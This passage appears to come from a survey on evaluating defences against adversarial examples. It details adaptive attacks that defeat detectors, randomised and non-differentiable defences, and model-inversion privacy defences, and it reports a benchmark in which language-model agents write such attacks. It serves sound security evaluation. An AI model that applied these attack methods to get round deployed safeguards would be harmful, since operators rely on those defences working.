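Some of the faults were elementary. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Against Mixup inference, the new attack left the defended model's accuracy only 1.4 percentage points above that of the same model without the defence. Attacks on two other defences failed because they optimised the wrong objective.

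### A detector that adds noise

Roth and colleagues' defence, "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input. It assumes that noise changes the logits of a clean image only slightly, but changes those of an adversarial image a lot. For the predicted class y and every other class i, the detector computes

(z_y − z_i on the input) − (average of z_y − z_i on noisy copies).

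This is how much the predicted class's lead drops when noise is added. The detector rejects the input if the drop exceeds a threshold for any class i. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 4.

| Input | Lead | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 | accepted |
| PGD example | 40 | 15 | 25 | rejected |
| Minimum-change example | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | rejected |
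| Example with a clean image's logits | 10 | 8 | 2 | accepted |

PGD raises the wrong class's lead as far as it can, which makes the lead suspiciously large. A minimum-change attack such as Carlini–Wagner stops just past the class boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back. The designers also combined PGD with EOT so that the image would still be misclassified after noise was added. This raised the average lead under noise, but the lead without noise was still abnormally large. None of these attacks was designed to give the wrong class an ordinary lead, which would make the adversarial image look clean to the detector.

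Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

the squared distance between the two images' logits. The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at ε = 8/255. It caught 17% of the new ones, and 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. With more kinds of noise, each test has to be more lenient to keep the same rate of false alarms.

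Averaging the new objective over random noise (EOT) brought detection to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on clean images, and every example still fooled the classifier. The designers' own EOT attack had failed because its objective produced examples that the detector could easily spot. The new attack may not work on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match to those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues leave that case open.

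### One detector for each class

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence by Yin and colleagues, to withstand their attacks. The defence is simple, and Yin and colleagues had tested it with a reasonable adaptive attack. It trains one detector per class. The detector for class i gives each image a score hᵢ, which should be high for clean images of that class and low for images of other classes, even after an attack. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and the system rejects the image if that class's detector scores it too low.

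The designers' attack first changed the image until the classifier gave a wrong answer. It then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the true class. But only the detector for the predicted class determines whether the image is rejected. If the classifier calls a cat a dog while the horse detector has the highest score, the attack raises the horse detector's score instead of the dog detector's, and the dog detector may still reject the image.

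The replacement attack targets one wrong class t throughout. It raises t's logit until it exceeds every other logit by a small margin, then raises h_t. Running this for 100 steps against each wrong class cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every detector's score equally achieves this without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised h_t minus the highest other score until h_t was the highest, then maximised h_t alone. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

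Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so the defence seems to keep some real robustness. The designers' attack was weaker because its loss could rise without bringing the attack closer to success, a flaw that extra steps can't reliably correct.

### Comparable scores or fitted attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence. For any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on defences that detect and reject inputs, including both of the examples above.

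The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, and a tiny change to the image can alter which values those are. The loss is therefore full of small jumps, and the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the loss nearby. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that averages the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Their attack ran for 100 steps, so it needed about 2 million gradients per image, roughly a thousand times as many as AutoAttack. Some of its advantage may come from this extra computation.

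An attack designed for one defence is not always stronger than a standard suite. On ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack's version for random defences left 26.3% accuracy, compared with 32% under Tramèr and colleagues' attack, though the two teams may have tested different trained copies. On ordinary PGD-trained networks, AutoAttack does about as well as attacks that specialists developed over years. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.04%, while the best attack in their public challenge as of August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%. On their MNIST model, AutoAttack left 88.50% accuracy, half a point more than the best attack in the MNIST challenge by August 2021.

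The two camps partly agree. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. They point out that even researchers who try to follow published guidelines can evaluate their defences badly, and a suite with no settings to tune prevents some of those mistakes. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. It invites outside researchers to submit stronger results and, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes, lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack score.

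Tramèr and colleagues also want papers to include standard attacks as a sanity check, but in an appendix. The remaining disagreement is over which result should come first. AutoAttack works well for ranking networks that differ mainly in how they were trained. But the robust accuracy it reports for a defence with an unusual component can be far too high, and only an attack aimed at that component can show by how much.

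In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from simulated oscillators that start in random states. They report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. They warn that this figure is not directly comparable with RobustBench scores, but they do compare it with 71.29% for the diffusion purifier DiffPure under the same type of test.

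But Kassis and colleagues had used exact gradients to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 39.45% under a majority vote of ten purifications, so a high score in this test is weak evidence. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack, a transfer attack and a test with random noise. The only part of these tests designed for the oscillators was the averaging over the random starting states.

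### Automating the adaptive attack

Software can automate part of the work of fitting an attack to a defence. HO-FMN, described earlier, searches for the best loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for each model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* uses a program to choose a combination of AutoAttack's components. Both methods search only among options that a person has supplied, so neither would have produced the idea of matching one image's logits to another's.

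A language model that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack has no such limit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a research archive over ten years, and narrowed them to 211 papers on varied image defences with public code. They got the defences from only 46 of these papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

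The language model receives the defence's code, a working version of its forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. Giving it the paper as well did not help. The model has to return altered images, and the attack succeeds if accuracy on them is less than half the accuracy on the original images. The team's agent, a program that lets the model run code and read the results, divides the work into four stages. The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, on which each model completed each stage.

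| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, breaking 11 of the 51 real defences, or about 21%. It failed on 20 before the attack began because it could not get the defence to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a correct fix for obfuscated gradients, and fixing them is the part of the work that most needs an adaptive attack. In one case, it replaced a missing derivative with a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

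The 24 rewritten defences were much easier to break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in handling messy research code.

These results date from March 2025, and current models would probably do considerably better. Carlini and colleagues noted that agents' scores on a software-engineering benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. A successful attack in their own benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because the team may have simplified it or used poor settings. The team suggests that a similar test could one day cover defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a language model's safety restrictions), but cautions that research on jailbreaks is still young by comparison.

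### Fixed attacks in privacy research

Researchers who try to stop attackers from reconstructing training data have made the same mistake. In a model inversion attack, someone who has a face classifier's weights uses an image generator to search for a face that the classifier assigns to a particular person. If the search works, the result resembles that person's training photographs. Evaluators usually measure leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as the right person.

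Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that papers often tested new defences with one published attack at its original settings, even when the defence changed the gradients that the attack relied on. They kept the same image generator but multiplied the learning rate by ten and replaced the loss with either cross-entropy or a variant with negative label smoothing.

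The variant sets the target probability slightly above 1 for the chosen person, at about 1.05, and slightly below 0 for everyone else. The loss's derivative with respect to the chosen person's logit is the predicted probability minus the target. As that probability approaches 1, the derivative approaches 0 with ordinary cross-entropy but about −0.05 with the variant, so the attack always has a direction to follow.

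The table gives leakage on FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, for a ResNet-152 classifier. The last column shows the highest result from the standard attack and the two altered ones.

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |

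Under the standard attack, NegLS seemed to cut leakage by 87% compared with the undefended model, but under the stronger attacks the reduction was only 29%. TL-DMI's reduction fell from 82% to 53%. Across all the models tested on FaceScrub, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The changes that strengthened the attacks were generic, so attacks fitted to each defence might recover still more.

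The recognition rate also depended on the evaluator. For one adversarially trained classifier, the usual evaluator recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained evaluator recognised 90.1% of the same images.

The weak tests had also obscured a trade-off between privacy and adversarial robustness. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) had found that three types of defence reduced leakage only by making models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their formula predicted leakage from accuracy on clean and adversarial images, but it fitted a wider set of defences poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317 (1 would be a perfect fit). With the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator, Smith and colleagues raised this to 0.740 without adding the new defences to the data used to fit the formula.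 Several defences had seemed to avoid the trade-off mainly because the standard attack failed against them.

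## Designing an evaluation, step by step

People who have built a defence usually want it to work, and a good evaluation has to counter that bias. In a talk on their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues said that the purpose of an evaluation is to try, and fail, to show that the defence is wrong. Most of the steps below come from a detailed guide that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences fail to satisfy them all.

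An invented defence for CIFAR-10 illustrates the procedure. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value, rounds each value to the nearest tenth, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It does this 20 times, with fresh noise each time, and returns the most common answer, but rejects the image if fewer than 15 of the 20 copies agree. Zhang and Liang (2019) proposed a similar defence in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*. It adds noise and then replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few colours sampled from the image.

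### Write a claim that an attack could refute

No experiment can refute the statement that a defence "improves robustness". A testable claim for the invented defence would be:

*On the CIFAR-10 test set, an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can make the system accept a wrong answer on at most half of the images. The attacker knows the weights, the rounding and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the system will draw, and submits each image once.*

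An attack that fools 5,001 of the 10,000 test images refutes this claim, but a single adversarial example does not, because the claim already allows for errors. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts this with a certified claim, which a single counterexample can refute because it states that no change within the budget alters the answer on a particular input.

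The defender may keep the noise draws secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh noise meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

The claim also limits what counts as a break. Adversarial examples with perturbations larger than 8/255 may be worth publishing, but they do not refute the claim. The limit of one submission matters too, because a system that classifies an image correctly 99% of the time will classify it correctly on all of 100 submissions only 37% of the time.

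### Test the attack where the answer is known

The evaluator first runs the attack code on the classifier alone, without noise, rounding or rejection. PGD should reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to nearly zero at 8/255. If it does not, the code or its settings are wrong, and any result on the defended model would be meaningless. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing only the parts meant to provide security and keeping any other changes to the network. If the model still appears robust, those other changes are probably interfering with the attack.

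Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a stricter test, which plants adversarial examples in the defended model and checks whether the attack finds them. For each clean image, it works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and a few on its edge.
2. Run all the points through every layer of the network except the last.
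3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points, and skip the image if it cannot do so perfectly.
4. Attack the new two-class model, starting from the clean image.

Every edge point is an adversarial example for the new model, so a sound attack should succeed on almost every image. The evaluator also tries random points, about one for each query the attack makes. If random sampling does as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

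Zimmermann and colleagues required attacks to find planted examples 95% of the time, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short. One attack found them only 4% of the time. Its code let the network's normalisation layers, which rescale values using batch statistics, keep updating during the attack. Freezing those layers and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

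Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the test was too easy and the other because its attack code worked. The second evaluation's mistake was to give the attack the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so the attack corrected some of the model's misclassifications.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the evaluator plants adversarial examples that the detector accepts. In the second, the evaluator plants examples that the detector rejects and checks whether the attack can find them, which exposes an attack that ignores the detector. The original attack on one detector scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second. An attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

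### List the components and their gradients

The next step is to write down everything that happens between the input and the final answer, with its effect on the gradient.

| Component | Effect on the gradient | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | changes with every draw | average over draws (EOT) |
| Rounding to the nearest tenth | zero almost everywhere | pass the gradient straight through (BPDA with the identity) |
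| Classifier | may vanish if the logits are large | use logits instead of probabilities |
| Majority vote | zero, because tiny changes rarely alter a count | use the logits of the individual copies |
| Rejection rule | zero, for the same reason | reward agreement between copies |

Athalye and colleagues combined EOT and BPDA in this way against two defences that were both random and non-differentiable.

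For the invented defence, a short calculation supports using the identity in place of rounding. The noise sometimes pushes a pixel across a threshold, so the rounded value, averaged over many draws, rises smoothly with the pixel's original value. With noise of 0.05 and thresholds 0.1 apart, the slope of that average stays between 0.986 and 1.014, ignoring the ends of the pixel range, which is close to the identity's slope of 1. With noise of only 0.01, the average would still rise in steps, with a slope near zero between thresholds and about 4 at each one, and the identity would be a much cruder approximation.

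A simple stand-in for a transformation can produce a stronger attack than an elaborate one. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) re-created BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. Accuracy was 52.32% when the attack used networks trained to imitate most of the transformations, and 36.49% when it used the identity function for all of them. It fell to 25.24% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed and trained networks elsewhere. An evaluator should therefore use exact gradients where possible and compare at least two stand-ins for the rest.

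Zhang and Liang attacked a smooth version of their own defence, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of the chosen colours. They averaged the gradients over several draws. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, they reported 94.4% accuracy with the defence and 12.0% without it. Sitawarin and colleagues caution that approximating the gradient may have weakened this attack.

### Choose an objective that covers the whole pipeline

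The attack on the invented defence has to make at least 15 of the 20 copies agree on the same wrong class. Maximising the average logit margin of a wrong class t does not guarantee this. Suppose t leads by 20 on ten copies and trails by 5 on the other ten. The average margin is 7.5, which looks like a success, but only ten copies agree on t, so the system rejects the image. The average margin is therefore not a consistent loss, which Tramèr and colleagues define as one where higher values always mean a stronger attack.

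Capping each copy's contribution largely fixes the fault:

maximise the average over noise draws of min(z_t − the highest other logit, κ).

With κ = 1, the example above scores −2 instead of 7.5, and the attack can raise the score only on the copies it has not yet fooled. The objective reaches its maximum of 1 only when t leads by at least 1 on every copy. The attack runs once for each wrong class.

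Tramèr and colleagues advise staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when a simpler attack fails, because faults in a simple attack are easier to find. If the invented defence had no rejection rule, the logit margin computed on the average of the copies' logits would be a natural loss to start with. Sitawarin and colleagues found that this worked better than averaging the cross-entropy loss over draws, the usual form of EOT. Their full attack also used a different optimiser and a modified backward pass, and it reduced accuracy on their own tuned random-transformation defence to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% under the usual attack.

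### Run the attacks in stages

The evaluator then puts the defence together one part at a time, so that a failure points to the part that caused it.

| Stage | Attack | Result that sends the evaluator back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier alone | PGD, 100 steps | accuracy stays well above zero |
| 2. Add rounding | PGD with identity BPDA | examples made at stage 1 succeed where this attack fails |
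| 3. Add one fixed noise draw | the same | the attack fails although nothing is random |
| 4. Add fresh noise and the vote | PGD with BPDA and EOT | doubling the steps or draws still lowers accuracy |
| 5. Add the rejection rule | the same, with the capped objective, nine target classes and five restarts | the system rejects many altered images that it also misclassifies |
| 6. Cross-check | Square Attack, an attack that uses only the predicted class, transfer from stage 1, random noise | any of them fools an image that stage 5 missed |
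| 7. Unlimited budget | the stage 5 attack with ε = 1 | success stays well below 100% |

The last stage uses ε = 1 instead of a uniform grey image because this defence might reject a grey image. With ε = 1, the attacker could submit a clean photograph from another class, which the system would normally accept. The other warning signs described earlier apply at every stage.

Stage 3 matters because randomness can hide a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest confirming that the attack works with one fixed random draw, then restoring the randomness gradually. They also note that current gradient-free attacks do badly on randomised models. A failed Square Attack at stage 6 is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, and the evaluator should repeat the attack on the model with its noise fixed.

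Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, go further and ask designers to publish a deterministic version of every random defence. When the purifier DiffPure used the same noise on every run, its accuracy under attack was 67%, compared with 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 88% for the ordinary version. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness. But their attack may have been weak against noise of any kind, since later attacks with exact gradients brought DiffPure's accuracy far below 67%.

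With the noise fixed, an evaluator can also check the gradients against a brute-force search. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six directions in the space of images, test a grid of points along them, and run PGD within the same directions. On an undefended network, the grid search found 98% of the images known to be vulnerable and a single PGD run found 92%. On k-winners-take-all, which obfuscates its gradients, the grid search found 95% and a single PGD run found 63%. Using 20 restarts raised PGD's result to 91%, which hid most of the difference.

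Noise can still make a defence slightly harder to attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) used BPDA with EOT against a defence that adds noise and then reduces the number of colour levels, much like the invented one. On 100 ImageNet images, confident adversarial examples needed an L2 distortion above 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the noise setting, while distortions below 0.02 were enough against the deterministic defences.

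### Score each input by its worst attack

An image is robust only if every attack fails on it, so the evaluator has to combine the results image by image. If three attacks run on the same ten images, for example, the evaluator counts the images on which all three fail.

| Attack | Inputs fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| C | 6 | 90% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

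If a paper lists the three accuracies separately, the worst case appears to be 60%, but an attacker who tries all three attacks succeeds on six of the ten inputs, which leaves an accuracy of 40%. Results from different restarts and target classes combine in the same way.

If a defence is random, the evaluator should also choose each final image by its average loss over one set of random draws, then score it on new draws. An attack that tries thousands of images and keeps the first that fools the model may have found one that works only for that draw. Sitawarin and colleagues give this as one reason why their defence kept 85.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than under the usual EOT attack. They score their examples ten times and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval.

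*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should score a randomised defence on its average prediction, using enough draws to estimate that average accurately. This suits a system that averages its predictions. The invented defence instead takes a vote of 20 copies, so its evaluator should score exactly that vote.

### Allow for sampling error

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of test inputs has a sampling error. For n inputs and a true accuracy p, the 95% margin is about

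1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±9.8 percentage points for 100 inputs, ±3.1 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. A test on 1,000 images therefore cannot establish a one-point improvement over a figure measured on different images.

Testing two defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose they differ on 60 of 1,000 images, with the first defence correct on 40 of these and the second on 20. The difference is 2 points with a margin of about ±1.5, so it is probably real. With separate samples the margin would be about ±4.4.

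None of these margins accounts for the possibility of a stronger attack. An average also doesn't show how much robustness varies between inputs. Jung and Szyller looked for the weakest cases by choosing 1% of CIFAR-10's training images that seemed easy to push across a class boundary and giving them wrong labels before adversarial training. At 8/255, PGD restored the original label on 91.10% of the relabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack fooled the network on 36.82% of the test images it had classified correctly. A network that has memorised a false label for one picture should be easy to push back to the true one, so the difference is less alarming than it looks. A graph of accuracy against ε shows more directly how robustness varies between ordinary inputs.

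### Budget the gradient computations

The cost of an attack on a random defence is

inputs × target classes × restarts × steps × noise draws.

With 1,000 inputs, nine classes, five restarts, 200 steps and 20 draws, the evaluation requires 180 million gradients. A small network that computes 5,000 gradients a second would finish in 10 hours, while a large one that computes 50 a second would need about six weeks.

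Most of the saving in computation comes from not attacking an image again once the network has misclassified it. Suppose one untargeted run of 100 steps, which takes 2 million gradients, fools the network on 600 of the 1,000 images. If the evaluator then runs the full attack on the other 400 using only the three highest-scoring wrong classes, it needs 24 million more. The total is 26 million gradients, or six days on the large network. A final check on a few of the remaining images should use all nine wrong classes, in case an attack succeeds with one of the six that were skipped.

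If six days is still too long, testing fewer inputs is better than weakening the attack. Testing a random sample of 250 images would take about a day and a half and widen the margin of error to ±6.2 points. Sampling error has a known size and can go in either direction, whereas a weak attack overstates robustness by an unknown amount.

A pilot on about 50 images can settle the number of steps and draws before the main run. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, so 200 may be too few. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain from averaging more than 10 gradients per step, but Tramèr and colleagues used 40 against ME-Net. One way to choose the number of draws is to compute two independent gradient averages and see how often their signs agree. If the signs often disagree, more draws should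 help.

Quick checks can also identify which models need the most work. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for gradient masking with three measures before running full attacks, and confirmed masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure does not measure how many models with masking the screen missed, so the screen is better for setting priorities than for ruling out masking.

### What to report

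Readers should be able to repeat the evaluation and see what it left out. A complete report gives:

- the dataset, the number of inputs and how the evaluator chose them;
- the norm and ε, with accuracy at several values of ε;
- each attack's loss, steps, step size, restarts and target classes;
- for random or non-differentiable defences, the number of draws and any stand-in gradients;
- accuracy on clean inputs, and the share of clean inputs that a detector rejects;
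- accuracy under each attack and under the worst attack per input, with its margin of error;
- the code, including library versions, and the weights of the model tested.

A defence may score highly because the attack was poorly implemented. For this reason, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, ask users to state the library's version number. The researchers raise the major version number whenever a bug fix would change published results.

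The released weights should be the ones that produced the published results, which was not the case for adversarial logit pairing. Missing code also makes evaluation take longer. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their 2018 study as they did evaluating them.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a new defence with each older defence's accuracy under the strongest published attack. If an older defence was reported to have 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%. The choice of norm also matters. *Auto-ART* found that testing under a single norm hid a gap of 23.5 points between a model's reported accuracy and its worst result across several norms.

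### What a certificate adds

Attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certified robustness gives a lower bound by proving that, for a given input, no change within a stated distance alters the model's answer. If the best attack within that distance leaves 45% accuracy, and 30% of the inputs are both correctly classified and certified, then worst-case accuracy is between 30% and 45%, provided the proof and its implementation are correct.

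Interval bound propagation, one of the main methods, follows the range of possible values through each layer of the network. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the input and certifies the most common answer, with a small chance of error. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

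The formula applies to the invented defence's vote because the rounding comes after the noise and so counts as part of the classifier. With σ = 0.05, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.064. An L∞ change that moves all 3,072 values equally reaches that radius when each value moves by only 0.3 of a pixel level, whereas the defence claims to resist changes of 8 levels. Certifying 8 levels with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The certificate also requires fresh noise and far more than 20 copies, so the fixed-noise version used for testing has no certificate.

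Zhang and Liang derived a different certificate for their defence. They showed that restricting pixels to a few colours can make the noisy versions of a clean and an altered image harder to tell apart, which limits how much any classifier's answers can differ between the two.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make deployed systems secure. A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on every image, and an adversarial image can be certified with its wrong label. An evaluator with a labelled test set can exclude certified answers that are wrong, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

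Their other objections concern coverage and computation. Certified distances are often so small that imperceptible changes lie outside them, and a certificate under one norm may cover very little under another, as in the invented case. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations. Bound propagation needs more memory and time as the network grows, while smoothing works with almost any network but needs many forward passes. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so only trusted users should have access to them.

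They respond to the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none by saying that the word "guarantee" may lead people to drop other safeguards. This objection is to how people present certificates, so an evaluator who states the norm, the radius and the inputs covered can still use the lower bound. Carlini and colleagues prefer provable methods to attacks alone when both are available, but point out that a proof about particular test images does not extend to the new images a system will process in use.
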